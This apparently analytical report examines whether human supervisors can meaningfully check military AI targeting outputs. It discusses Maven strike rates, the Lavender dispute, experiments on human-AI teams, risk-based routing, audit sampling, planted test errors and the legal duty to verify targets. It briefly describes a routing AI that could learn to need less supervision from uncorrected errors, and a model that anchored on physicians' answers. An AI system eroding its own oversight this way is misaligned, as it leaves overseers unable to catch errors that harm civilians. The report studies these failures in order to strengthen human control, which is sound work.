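The supply of weapons also limits how many nominations can lead to an attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting* that faster targeting will quickly use up artillery units' ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. If a force can attack only 1,000 targets a day, its ten supervisors could ignore the other 4,000 and spend 14.4 minutes on each of the 1,000. A person or the software would still have to pick the 1,000, and if the software does it, the supervisors barely oversee that choice.

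### The pace of the Iran campaign

In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the total was about 6,000 after ten days and had passed 12,000 by early April 2026.

The first day's total works out to one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long people spent checking each target. The United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades. If ten people had spent six 40-hour weeks checking 1,000 targets before the war, each target would have received 2.4 hours of checking, and the strikes could still have come 86 seconds apart.

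The pace also slowed, which is consistent with working from a prepared list. After the first day, it averaged about 560 targets a day until the tenth day, then a little over 200 a day until early April. A shortage of weapons or targets could also explain the slowdown.

People may have time to check a target and not use it, as the long-outdated record of the school in Minab shows. But lack of time is a better explanation for errors about targets that US forces found during the campaign. Manson said that many targets would have been moving or would not have been on a list beforehand. The totals combine these with the planned targets, although a supervisor may have had weeks to check a planned target and minutes to check one found during the campaign.

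The totals also help to test different meanings of "process". If Maven had processed 5,000 targets on each of the first ten days, it would have processed 50,000, while US forces struck about 6,000. Supervisors may have rejected the other 44,000, the software may have filtered them out, or many may have been duplicates or targets for later. Ten supervisors on duty around the clock would have had an average of 2.9 minutes for each of the 50,000, or 24 minutes for each of the 6,000. We can't tell which figure is closer to the actual review time without knowing how many outputs reached a person.

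Official statements leave the same gap. On 11 March, Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both may be true, but the effect on oversight depends on which processes are faster. Gathering the reports on a target faster gives the supervisor more time to read them, but if the reading itself is cut to seconds, the supervisor may check very little before making the final decision.

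Manson herself said that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI". Commentators disagree about how the pace affected oversight. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports experts' view that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls it a misunderstanding that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. The strike totals cannot settle this because they count only what US forces hit, so they don't show how people reviewed the strikes beforehand.

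### A targeter who kept clicking accept

Manson's best evidence about checking is an account of one army artillery targeter, who was sceptical of Maven at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up on his screen. According to GZERO Media, he could see little about why the software had flagged them. Manson concludes more broadly that the process is now so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

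This is worrying, particularly because he couldn't see the reasons and so had little to judge except whether each target looked right. But a long run of acceptances is weak evidence of bad checking if the system is usually right. A perfect supervisor would accept 20 outputs in a row about two times in three if 98 percent of outputs were correct, but only about once in a million tries if half were. The account leaves out how accurate the system was at the time and whether other people examined the targets after he accepted them.

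Acceptance rates are a poor way for a headquarters to spot careless supervisors. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and that supervisors never refuse a correct one. A supervisor who catches 80 percent of the errors refuses 40 outputs and accepts 96 percent, while one who catches 30 percent refuses 15 and accepts 98.5 percent. The second misses more than three times as many errors, but their acceptance rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points. A supervisor who refused 40 outputs at random would also accept 96 percent, but would catch only about two of the 50 errors.

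Logged viewing times are somewhat more informative. A supervisor who had a nomination open for two seconds cannot have compared two images, but one who had it open for two minutes may have spent that time reviewing it carefully or doing something else.

### The dispute over Lavender

The most disputed figure for the length of a check comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where the military reportedly used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers spent as little as 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, treats this as a documented case and cites both Abraham and Human Rights Watch. These are independent sources only if Human Rights Watch had its own witnesses.

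At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 180 people an hour. But if the account is right, the check was too narrow as well as too short. Suppose Lavender had wrongly marked 100 people, of whom 10 were women. An officer who checked only whether each person was a man could catch at most those 10, so d could not exceed 0.1. The officer would miss the other 90 even after spending an hour on each. More time helps only if supervisors use it to look for the errors the system makes.

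The Israeli military denied the account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a system that identifies militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to descriptions of the military's procedure, the main review happens in a target room, where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers go over suggested targets, and only a commander can decide to attack.

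Later reporting also casts doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack, which is a matter of the rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and do not otherwise discuss the controversy, so it is a reason for caution about the original claim rather than a refutation.

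The two explanations are linked, because the confidence that commanders require also determines how many outputs people have to check. In the earlier launcher example, lowering the tool's threshold raised the number of alerts from 169 to 1,660. The same staff would then have about a tenth of the time for each alert. Commanders who accept lower confidence therefore need many more people to check the alerts, or have to accept shorter checks.

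The target room could be an effective safeguard. If a first officer catches 30 percent of 50 errors, 35 remain, and if the target room catches 80 percent of those, only 7 get through. This assumes that the target room reviews every output and has evidence the first officer did not use. Its senior members are also busy, and they may have reviewed buildings thoroughly while individuals got quicker reviews. Both accounts could then be accurate, but about different targets. To find out, an investigator would need to know which outputs went to the target room, how long it spent on them and how many it rejected.

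### Whether sorting by machine frees time for the hard cases

Supporters of these systems argue that software gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven at the start, said in March 2026 that before such technologies his people spent "like 3 percent" of their time analysing data and 97 percent gathering it. If software did all the gathering, they could spend about 33 times as long on analysis. With five times as many targets, each could get more than six times as much analysis time as before.

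The argument does not hold for every increase in volume. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each handles 100 times as many targets. Even if each person had 33 times as much time for analysis, each target would get only a third of the time it got before. This is only a rough bound, because Cukor's percentages were a spoken estimate and many of the 2,000 may never have analysed a target.

A second point in the software's favour is that without it, people may not look at all. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Some outputs also help protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a tool that detects civilians moving through an area. Its users confirm or reject each detection before adding it to their check for possible harm. Switching this tool off to reduce the workload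 would give staff more time for each target, but they would know less about who was nearby.

There is also a little evidence that users notice when the software gets worse. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. But a general decline is easier to notice than one wrong nomination among hundreds of good ones, and developers will not always be nearby.

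Whether sorting outputs into hard and easy cases helps depends on how the errors are split between the two groups. Suppose 20 people have one hour to check 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. A 40-second check catches 30 percent of the errors, a 72-second check catches half, and a six-minute check catches 80 percent. The software can sort the outputs into 100 hard cases, which get six minutes each, and 900 easy ones, which get 40 seconds each. This takes the same total time as checking every output for 72 seconds.

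| | Errors among the hard cases | Errors among the easy cases | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting, 72 seconds for each output | – | – | 25 |
| Sorting finds most of the errors | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Sorting is no better than chance | 5 | 45 | about 33 |

Good sorting cuts the errors that pass from 25 to 15 without extra work. Random sorting lets more errors pass, because it takes time away from the outputs that contain most of them. But the software may also rate a wrong output as easy. For example, an out-of-date record of a building, with a complete file and correct coordinates, could well end up among the 900.

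To settle the argument for a real headquarters, someone would need to record how many outputs the software produced, how many it dropped by itself, how many a person opened and for how long, and how many led to an attack. They would also need to check afterwards which outputs were wrong, and to include a fair number of those marked easy in that check. These records would show whether the software's sorting places the errors among the outputs people have time to check.

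They would also show what the staff did with the time saved. A headquarters can use that time for longer checks, but it can also cut staff, as in Probasco's account of the XVIII Airborne Corps, or take on more targets, as in the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Neither of these gives a supervisor more time to check each output. The most direct test would be to give the same supervisors a normal volume of outputs one day and half as many the next, using outputs already known to be right or wrong. If they catch no greater share of the errors on the quieter day, lack of time is probably not why they miss them.

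## Methods for making the check more effective

Besides giving supervisors more time, a headquarters can try to direct their attention, make them think for themselves, measure their performance or reduce what they have to check. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from medicine and from experiments with students or online volunteers because, as Kahn and colleagues note, behavioural research in military settings is scarce. A doctor who reads scans with software does a job much like a military image analyst's, except that the analyst may face an adversary who is trying to deceive them.

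### Whether adding a person improves results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

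People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows this difference well because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
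| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they were often wrong when they overruled the AI.

Later studies mostly show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people doing a detection task benefited less from diagnostic aids than they could have, and they used better aids less efficiently.

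*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022–23, which gave some reason to think the loss was disappearing. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint about generative AI that covers almost entirely different studies, again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The estimate of the loss is less certain than the estimate of the gain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a comparison with AI alone.

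These results don't show that a headquarters should remove the supervisor. Most experiments measured accuracy by counting every error equally, while a commander may prefer missing five launchers to attacking one school. Participants also usually saw the same evidence as the AI. A supervisor who knows where the patrols are, or what the commander wants, can add useful information even if the software is better at reading images.

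The review does suggest giving the supervisor that part of the job. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided a task between people and AI in advance, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this does not show that the division caused the improvement. In the example of the launcher at the edge of the wood, the software might find vehicles while the supervisor looks only for civilian explanations and conflicting reports, instead of both deciding whether the vehicle is a launcher.

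### Confidence scores

Staff can check whether a detection tool is calibrated by grouping its outputs by score, establishing which were correct, and comparing the share of correct outputs in each group with the group's score. The figures below are invented and cover 400 outputs in each season.

| Score shown | Outputs | Right in summer | Right in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 182 (91%) | 130 (65%) |
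| 0.7 | 100 | 69 (69%) | 55 (55%) |
| 0.5 | 100 | 52 (52%) | 45 (45%) |

In summer the scores are off by about 1 percentage point on average. In winter the average gap is

(200 × 25 + 100 × 15 + 100 × 5) / 400 = 17.5 percentage points

and the highest scores are the furthest off. If the developers trained the tool on summer images, it has no examples from which to learn that snow should lower its scores.

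A staff can correct some calibration failures with arithmetic. When half the vehicles were launchers, the flags from the launcher tool in the first example were right 18 times for every error. In a region where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99 that a flag is right, which is a probability of about 15 percent. This correction works only if the tool still flags 90 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles. Snow or camouflage can change both rates, and the staff can then correct the scores only by checking a new batch of local outputs.

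Good calibration alone is not enough. If a tool gave every flag in that region a score of 0.15, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the supervisor couldn't use the scores to decide which flag to examine first.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether seeing a confidence score helps people make better decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. But *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an earlier study that found no evidence of better accuracy, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect either. In a study of breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low scores made clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer, but their performance fell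 slightly.

That last result makes sense because a low score leads people to spend time on an output and to doubt it, which helps if the output is wrong and hurts if it is right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's displayed certainty was high. The difference was small, 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but a badly calibrated tool would push the supervisor's confidence in the wrong direction too.

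### Explanations

An explanation helps if it makes errors faster to find. Suppose a supervisor has ten minutes to check a nomination that contains 20 claims. At five minutes to trace each claim to its source, the supervisor can check only two. The supervisor can check all 20 if each claim links to the report or the part of the image it came from and this cuts the time per check to 30 seconds. A fluent paragraph about why a vehicle fits "known patterns of launcher deployment" saves no time, because the supervisor still has to find the evidence.

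This may be why the experiments look contradictory. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

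*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately by showing participants the answer first. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8 percent, and seeing the explanation afterward did not raise it further. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. If that rate held, participants would have been far more accurate if they had accepted every answer instead of judging each one.

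*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing explanations that support the AI's answer only when a user's trust is low, because earlier research it summarises found that such explanations cause people to rely on the AI too much. A headquarters could do this only if it could tell whether the low trust was mistaken. A supervisor who has just noticed that the tool confuses crane trucks with launchers should trust it less, and a persuasive explanation at that moment would do harm.

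*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of a model's advice had a large overall effect on radiologists' accuracy. Standard advice raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though both gains could have been chance. A military staff therefore can't assume that one successful test of a model's advice also covers a new layout or a longer summary.

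The 2026 meta-analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, while the 2024 one found no significant effect. Newer models may produce better explanations, or the experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes a study as finding that soldiers were more sceptical of algorithms when the stakes were high, and that this aversion shifted once the system provided explanations. This account is second-hand. Less aversion is also an improvement only if the advice is worth following. Schoeffer (2025) argues more generally that researchers should measure how much people rely on AI separately from how good their decisions are. A method that doubles the number of outputs supervisors accept may make the check more or less effective.

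### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Supervisors can reduce anchoring by writing down what they see before the software's label appears, as the West Point cadets had to. If the two answers differ, the supervisor knows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence that the label is right than it would be if the supervisor had seen the label first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American physicians to test whether it matters if they see an AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis. One group saw the AI's output first. The other wrote its own diagnosis first, then pasted it into the AI, which compared it with its own output and commented on where they disagreed.

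| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | – |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the abstract) | – |

The difference between the two orders could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. This seems to count against writing one's own answer first, but the AI in this trial was better than the physicians on average. When the other group revised its answers, its scores for those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the AI's advice helped far more often than it hurt. A supervisor's first judgement matters most when the software is wrong, and the trial had too few such cases to test that well.

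The AI, like the physicians, needed protection from anchoring. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but when Everett and colleagues compared its answers in the two groups, they saw signs that it had anchored on what the physician wrote. A military system that asks for the supervisor's view should therefore finish its own analysis first and keep the supervisor's answer out of the model's input. Otherwise the two may agree because they have copied from each other.

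Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, writing an answer first added 92 seconds per case, or about 15 percent. The same percentage would add 18 seconds to a two-minute check. If the supervisor is already busy 80 percent of the time, that would lengthen the average wait for a nomination from 8 to about 26 minutes. A headquarters could limit the delay by hiding the label on only a random tenth of nominations, or only on those that involve buildings.

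Other prompts interrupt the supervisor in smaller ways. The interface may ask for one fact that would prove the output wrong, or disable the accept button until the supervisor has viewed the label the algorithm ranked second. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which prompts that made people engage with an explanation reduced overreliance. Results for gentler prompts are weaker. In *Engaging with AI*, reflective questions led people to think more critically, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. A supervisor who answers the same question 200 times a day will probably also start giving the same reply each time.

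### Routing by risk

A staff can set rules for which outputs need a person's review instead of checking every output equally. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff describe such a design in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, which they worked out at the US Army War College with support from the XVIII Airborne Corps. They worried that thousands of detections would wait in a queue for an analyst while the enemy moved or fired.

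One controller sets the level of human involvement for each new detection using two numbers from 0 to 100, the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. It sorts each number into low, moderate or high, and nine rules cover the possible combinations. Human involvement is highest when both numbers are low and lowest when both are high.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories, so that small changes don't cause sudden jumps. In their example, a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high, and a tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate. Four rules then apply with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each. If the rules call for involvement of 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, where 1 is the maximum, the result is

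0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5

The controller treats anything below 0.25 as minimum, anything above 0.75 as maximum and the rest as moderate. (The paper gives the method and the first value; the other three are assumptions.)

At the maximum level of human checking, a person has to verify the detection, the choice of weapon and the assessment of danger to civilians and friendly forces before the target moves on. At the minimum level, software does all of this. At the moderate level, software also does all of this, but if the detection's confidence or the danger assessment misses a strict threshold, a person inspects that step. At every level, an officer makes the final decision to authorise the attack.

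The design has a clear advantage if confidence scores are good. Suppose the tool produces 1,000 detections, 600 of them with high confidence. Analysts have time to examine 400 carefully, and they catch 80 percent of the errors among those. An officer then quickly checks everything that remains and catches 30 percent of the errors still there.

| | Errors that pass if analysts check the 400 less confident detections | Errors that pass if they check 400 at random |
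|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: 18 confident errors, 80 others | 24 | 47 |
| Enemy uses good decoys: 90 confident errors, 80 others | 74 | 81 |

Routing halves the number of errors that pass on an ordinary day, but it barely helps once the enemy has built good decoys. In that case, 63 of the 74 errors that pass are high-confidence outputs that no analyst examined. Better decoys look more like launchers, so the algorithm is more likely to misidentify them with high confidence, and analysts are less likely to check them.

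Lowrance and colleagues treat the tool's softmax scores as probabilities, but they also write that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with partly hidden ones in winter. Their main safeguard is the officer at the end of the process, who receives a file in which software has chosen the target, paired it with a weapon and judged the danger. Every part of that file may rest on the same wrong label, so the officer should at least be able to see which steps a person verified.

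A commander whose troops are about to be overrun will reasonably accept more risk, as in an example from Lowrance and colleagues, but a dial with one setting for the whole mission treats a truck in an open field and a house in a village alike. The paper allows for more inputs, such as the likelihood of harm to civilians, and a rule that always sends decisions about buildings to a person would be simple to add. A related proposal, *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, would also adjust the software's autonomy to uncertainty in the environment. Snow or a new kind of decoy could then return decisions to people, provided a person or a system detects the change.

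Lowrance and colleagues proposed experiments with their controller but did not report any. They also suggested that AI might later learn the routing, with a reward or penalty depending on whether a person had to correct its past decisions. This would work badly if supervisors accept wrong outputs, because the software would learn from the lack of corrections that it needed less supervision.

### Sampling

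A staff can guard against confident errors by sending a random share of the high-confidence outputs to a careful checker. How much it learns depends on the size of the sample. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if 300 checks find no errors, the staff can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. A higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95 percent of the time.

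| Random checks with no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Time at ten minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 167 hours |

If the checker finds one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

The rule assumes that the checker recognises every error. A checker who catches only 70 percent would need about 430 clean checks to support the same conclusion. The rule also assumes a random sample. If analysts pick the outputs themselves, they may choose clear images that are quick to judge.

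A sample with no errors overall can still miss a high error rate in one category. If 12 of the 300 outputs are buildings, the staff can conclude only that fewer than about 22 percent of building nominations are wrong. Buildings may be the outputs the staff worries about most, so it should sample them separately. Last month's sample is also weak evidence of how the model performs after a later update or against a decoy the enemy has just begun to use.

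The main limitation of sampling is that it measures the system without correcting errors outside the sample. If the software produces 5,000 outputs and 1 percent are wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about three of the 50 errors, and the other 47 would go ahead. The staff can use the result to decide whether to have the controller rely less on confidence, retrain the tool or switch it off, but the decision would come too late to stop those 47.

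### Planted errors and second reviewers

A staff can use sampling to estimate how often the software is wrong. To estimate how often the supervisor notices, it can add nominations to the queue that it knows are wrong. Airport screening software similarly adds images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags, and tells the screener straight after each test that the image was fake.

If a supervisor refuses 35 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 70 percent, and the true rate is probably between 56 and 81 percent. The staff can then estimate how many real errors got through, which they could not do from the number of refusals alone. If the same supervisor refused 21 wrong nominations among 1,000 real ones, there were probably about 30 wrong nominations in total (21/0.7), so about 9 probably got through.

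Planting errors may also improve the check, because it makes errors less rare and provides the quick feedback that expertise requires. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports researchers' advice to test people and algorithms together when the technology performs well, when it is mediocre and when it performs poorly. A staff could follow this advice by planting a few errors on most days and many on some, to simulate a sudden change in conditions that the tool handles badly, such as snow.

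The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. Staff will find it easier to swap digits than to invent a convincing decoy, but supervisors who catch every swapped digit may still miss a well-made decoy. The system also has to withdraw each planted nomination before anyone can act on it, even if the supervisor accepts it. Running the test on a copy of the queue would be safest, but supervisors may behave differently if they know that nothing is at stake.

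The most familiar remedy is to add a second reviewer, and in many breast-screening programmes two radiologists read each mammogram. A second reviewer can catch errors the first missed, but not errors that are undetectable from the file, such as an outdated building record paired with an equally old image. Suppose each reviewer catches 70 of 100 errors. Both would miss only 9 if their misses were independent. If 20 of the errors are undetectable and the reviewers work independently on the other 80, they will both miss about 21 in total. A third reviewer would reduce this only to about 20.

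Giving the second reviewer different evidence is better than adding a third reviewer. The second reviewer might start from a recent satellite image without seeing the file, or might not be told what the first reviewer decided. People may not see the need for this, because a second opinion based on the same material is reassuring. Ben Yaakov and colleagues report earlier findings that people trust predictions more when they come from overlapping sources, although such predictions are often less accurate.

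### Approving rules or batches

Supervisors who can't examine each output may instead approve outputs in groups, or approve a rule that the software then applies. For example, a commander might allow the software to nominate, without further review at that stage, any vehicle that has launched a rocket in the past ten minutes and is at least 500 metres from a building. Kumashiro's idea of putting part of the commander's intent into the software beforehand is a version of this, as are Lowrance and colleagues' nine rules.

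Reviewers can give a rule far more thought than any single nomination. A lawyer, an engineer and an intelligence officer could spend a morning discussing it and testing it on old cases. If it would have matched 400 vehicles last month and misidentified 8 of them, they would know that 2 percent of its matches were wrong and could look at what those 8 had in common.

With a rule, one mistake can repeat across many cases. If the map of buildings leaves out a camp that displaced families set up last week, the rule treats every vehicle near their tents as being far from civilians. A supervisor who saw one of the images might notice the tents, but the people who approved the rule saw only its wording. Each rule therefore needs an expiry date and a limited area, and someone has to keep checking samples of the outputs it lets through.

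Approving a batch is riskier if the supervisor looks at only part of it. Suppose the software presents 200 vehicles at a depot, and the supervisor checks 20 at random and finds all of them correct. At 95 percent confidence, up to 26 of the 200 could still be wrong. That may be tolerable if all the vehicles are parked inside a fenced military depot, but not if the software grouped them only because their scores were similar. The supervisor would do better to ask what the outputs have in common and whether an exception would show up, for instance if the list were sorted by distance from the nearest house.

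### Training and incident records

All of these methods require people who know how the tool fails. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) recommends that operators combine classroom instruction with practice. Those who work with tools for lethal decisions could also have to pass a rigorous exam before their commander qualifies them for a particular role. The paper cites the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's training programme as an early example.

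They offer no evidence yet that such training improves the check. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the cadet experiment, in which researchers compared cadets with civilians and didn't train anyone. The Ohio State researchers warn that good AI and brief training are not enough. A more convincing exam would include planted errors, set a minimum share that must be caught, and require a new test after a major model update.

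Training can also aim at the wrong result. In October 2025, Dstl, the British defence laboratory, held trials with military medics to study trust in AI, including whether matching a system to a person's way of making decisions helps. Dstl hopes that more confidence in delegating will let medics treat more casualties quickly. That aim is sensible for triage when medics are scarce, but a supervisor who checks a system's output needs to know when not to trust it.

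The responsible-AI officers that CSET proposes would also report incidents up the chain of command and tell their unit what others have learned. Probasco and colleagues want those reports in a central repository that operators and researchers can search. They think the military should publish some of them, partly so that another country is less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. When they wrote in April 2025, the Pentagon was still developing a process for documenting harm from such incidents.

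A repository helps a supervisor only if its contents appear when they are needed, which the analyst's 2019 note about the site in Minab did not. For example, a report that a model mistakes drilling rigs for launchers should appear beside the next launcher detection near a well.

The records also need to cover more than accidents. Each unit has to log how many outputs it received and checked, because twelve errors in 1,000 outputs is a hundred times the error rate of twelve in 100,000. It should also record wrong nominations that supervisors refused, which will far outnumber wrong attacks and show the same faults without the harm. If commanders treat a high count as evidence of a bad unit, people will stop reporting, and the unit with the fewest recorded incidents may be the one that checks least carefully.

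Fear of blame can distort how officers check an output. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that commanders tend to treat confident, precise output as definitive guidance, and that the legal and career consequences of a wrong choice reinforce this. If officers are blamed more for wrongly overruling the software than for wrongly following it, accepting its output is safer for them, whatever the evidence shows. Investigators could counter this by asking in both cases what evidence the officer looked at before deciding.

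## When a check is adequate in law and policy

An investigator needs a standard to judge whether an officer looked at enough evidence. For attacks, the main standard is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. This duty continues after approval, so if a supervisor accepts the launcher nomination at 14:00 and a patrol reports at 14:10 that the vehicle is a crane truck, somebody has to be able to recall the aircraft.

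More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including the United Kingdom. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and Iran are not parties either. These countries are still bound by customary international law, which grows out of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. A 2005 study by the ICRC lists the duty to verify targets as customary in wars between states and in civil wars. The US government disputed the study's methods, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

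Additional Protocol I and US policy treat doubt slightly differently. Under Article 52 of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a school or house is in military use must presume that it isn't. The Pentagon denied for years that customary international law contained such a presumption. Under its law-of-war manual, as revised in July 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

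Whether a check is adequate depends largely on what "feasible" means. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means practicable or practically possible, taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A plausibility check might therefore be all that is feasible when the target is a launcher about to fire. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, a supervisor who could have asked for a new image but didn't has probably not done everything feasible.

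It isn't always clear whose check counts. The officer who authorises the strike decides upon the attack. An analyst who accepted a detection six hours earlier may or may not count as someone who planned the attack, even though the officer's file may depend on the analyst's acceptance of that detection.

### The reasonable commander

An attack on a military target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty has no formula for this comparison. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable-commander standard.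 It excludes hindsight, but it does not excuse a commander who missed an on-screen warning that a reasonable person would have read.

Software often contributes a number to the proportionality assessment, and Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that decision-support systems may reduce the assessment to a calculation. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths that militaries have used as a threshold in approving strikes. Suppose the cutoff is 5. One strike is expected to kill four civilians and destroy an empty truck, while another is expected to kill six and destroy a launcher about to fire on a town. Only the first is below the cutoff, but it is probably excessive, and the second may well be lawful.

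The number can also omit what the commander most needs to know. An estimate of four deaths may mean that three to five people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 90 percent chance of killing nobody and a 10 percent chance of killing 40, because the building might be a school. In the second case the commander has a reason to find out what the building is, but cannot tell that from the average alone.

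### What the supervisor knew, could have learned and had time to learn

Both standards depend on information, so for someone who relies on a system's output they come down to similar questions.

The supervisor's knowledge includes the output, any warnings attached to it, and what training or experience has taught them about the tool. Someone who has seen the software mistake drilling rigs for launchers can't reasonably accept a launcher detection beside a well without a second look. A new supervisor who had never heard of the problem might be blameless, and the question would then be why nobody had told them.

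It is harder to settle what the supervisor could have found out. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a "human rubber stamp" as someone who plans, decides upon or launches an attack based solely on a system's output. The alternative is to assess the attack using all reasonably available information, including the output. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on how long the supervisor took or how sensible the output looked, but it can be difficult to decide what counts as reasonably available. If the target is a fixed building, a recent photograph that another agency can send within half an hour is reasonably available. A note in a database the supervisor has never heard of probably isn't, though the organisation could have connected that database to the supervisor's system.

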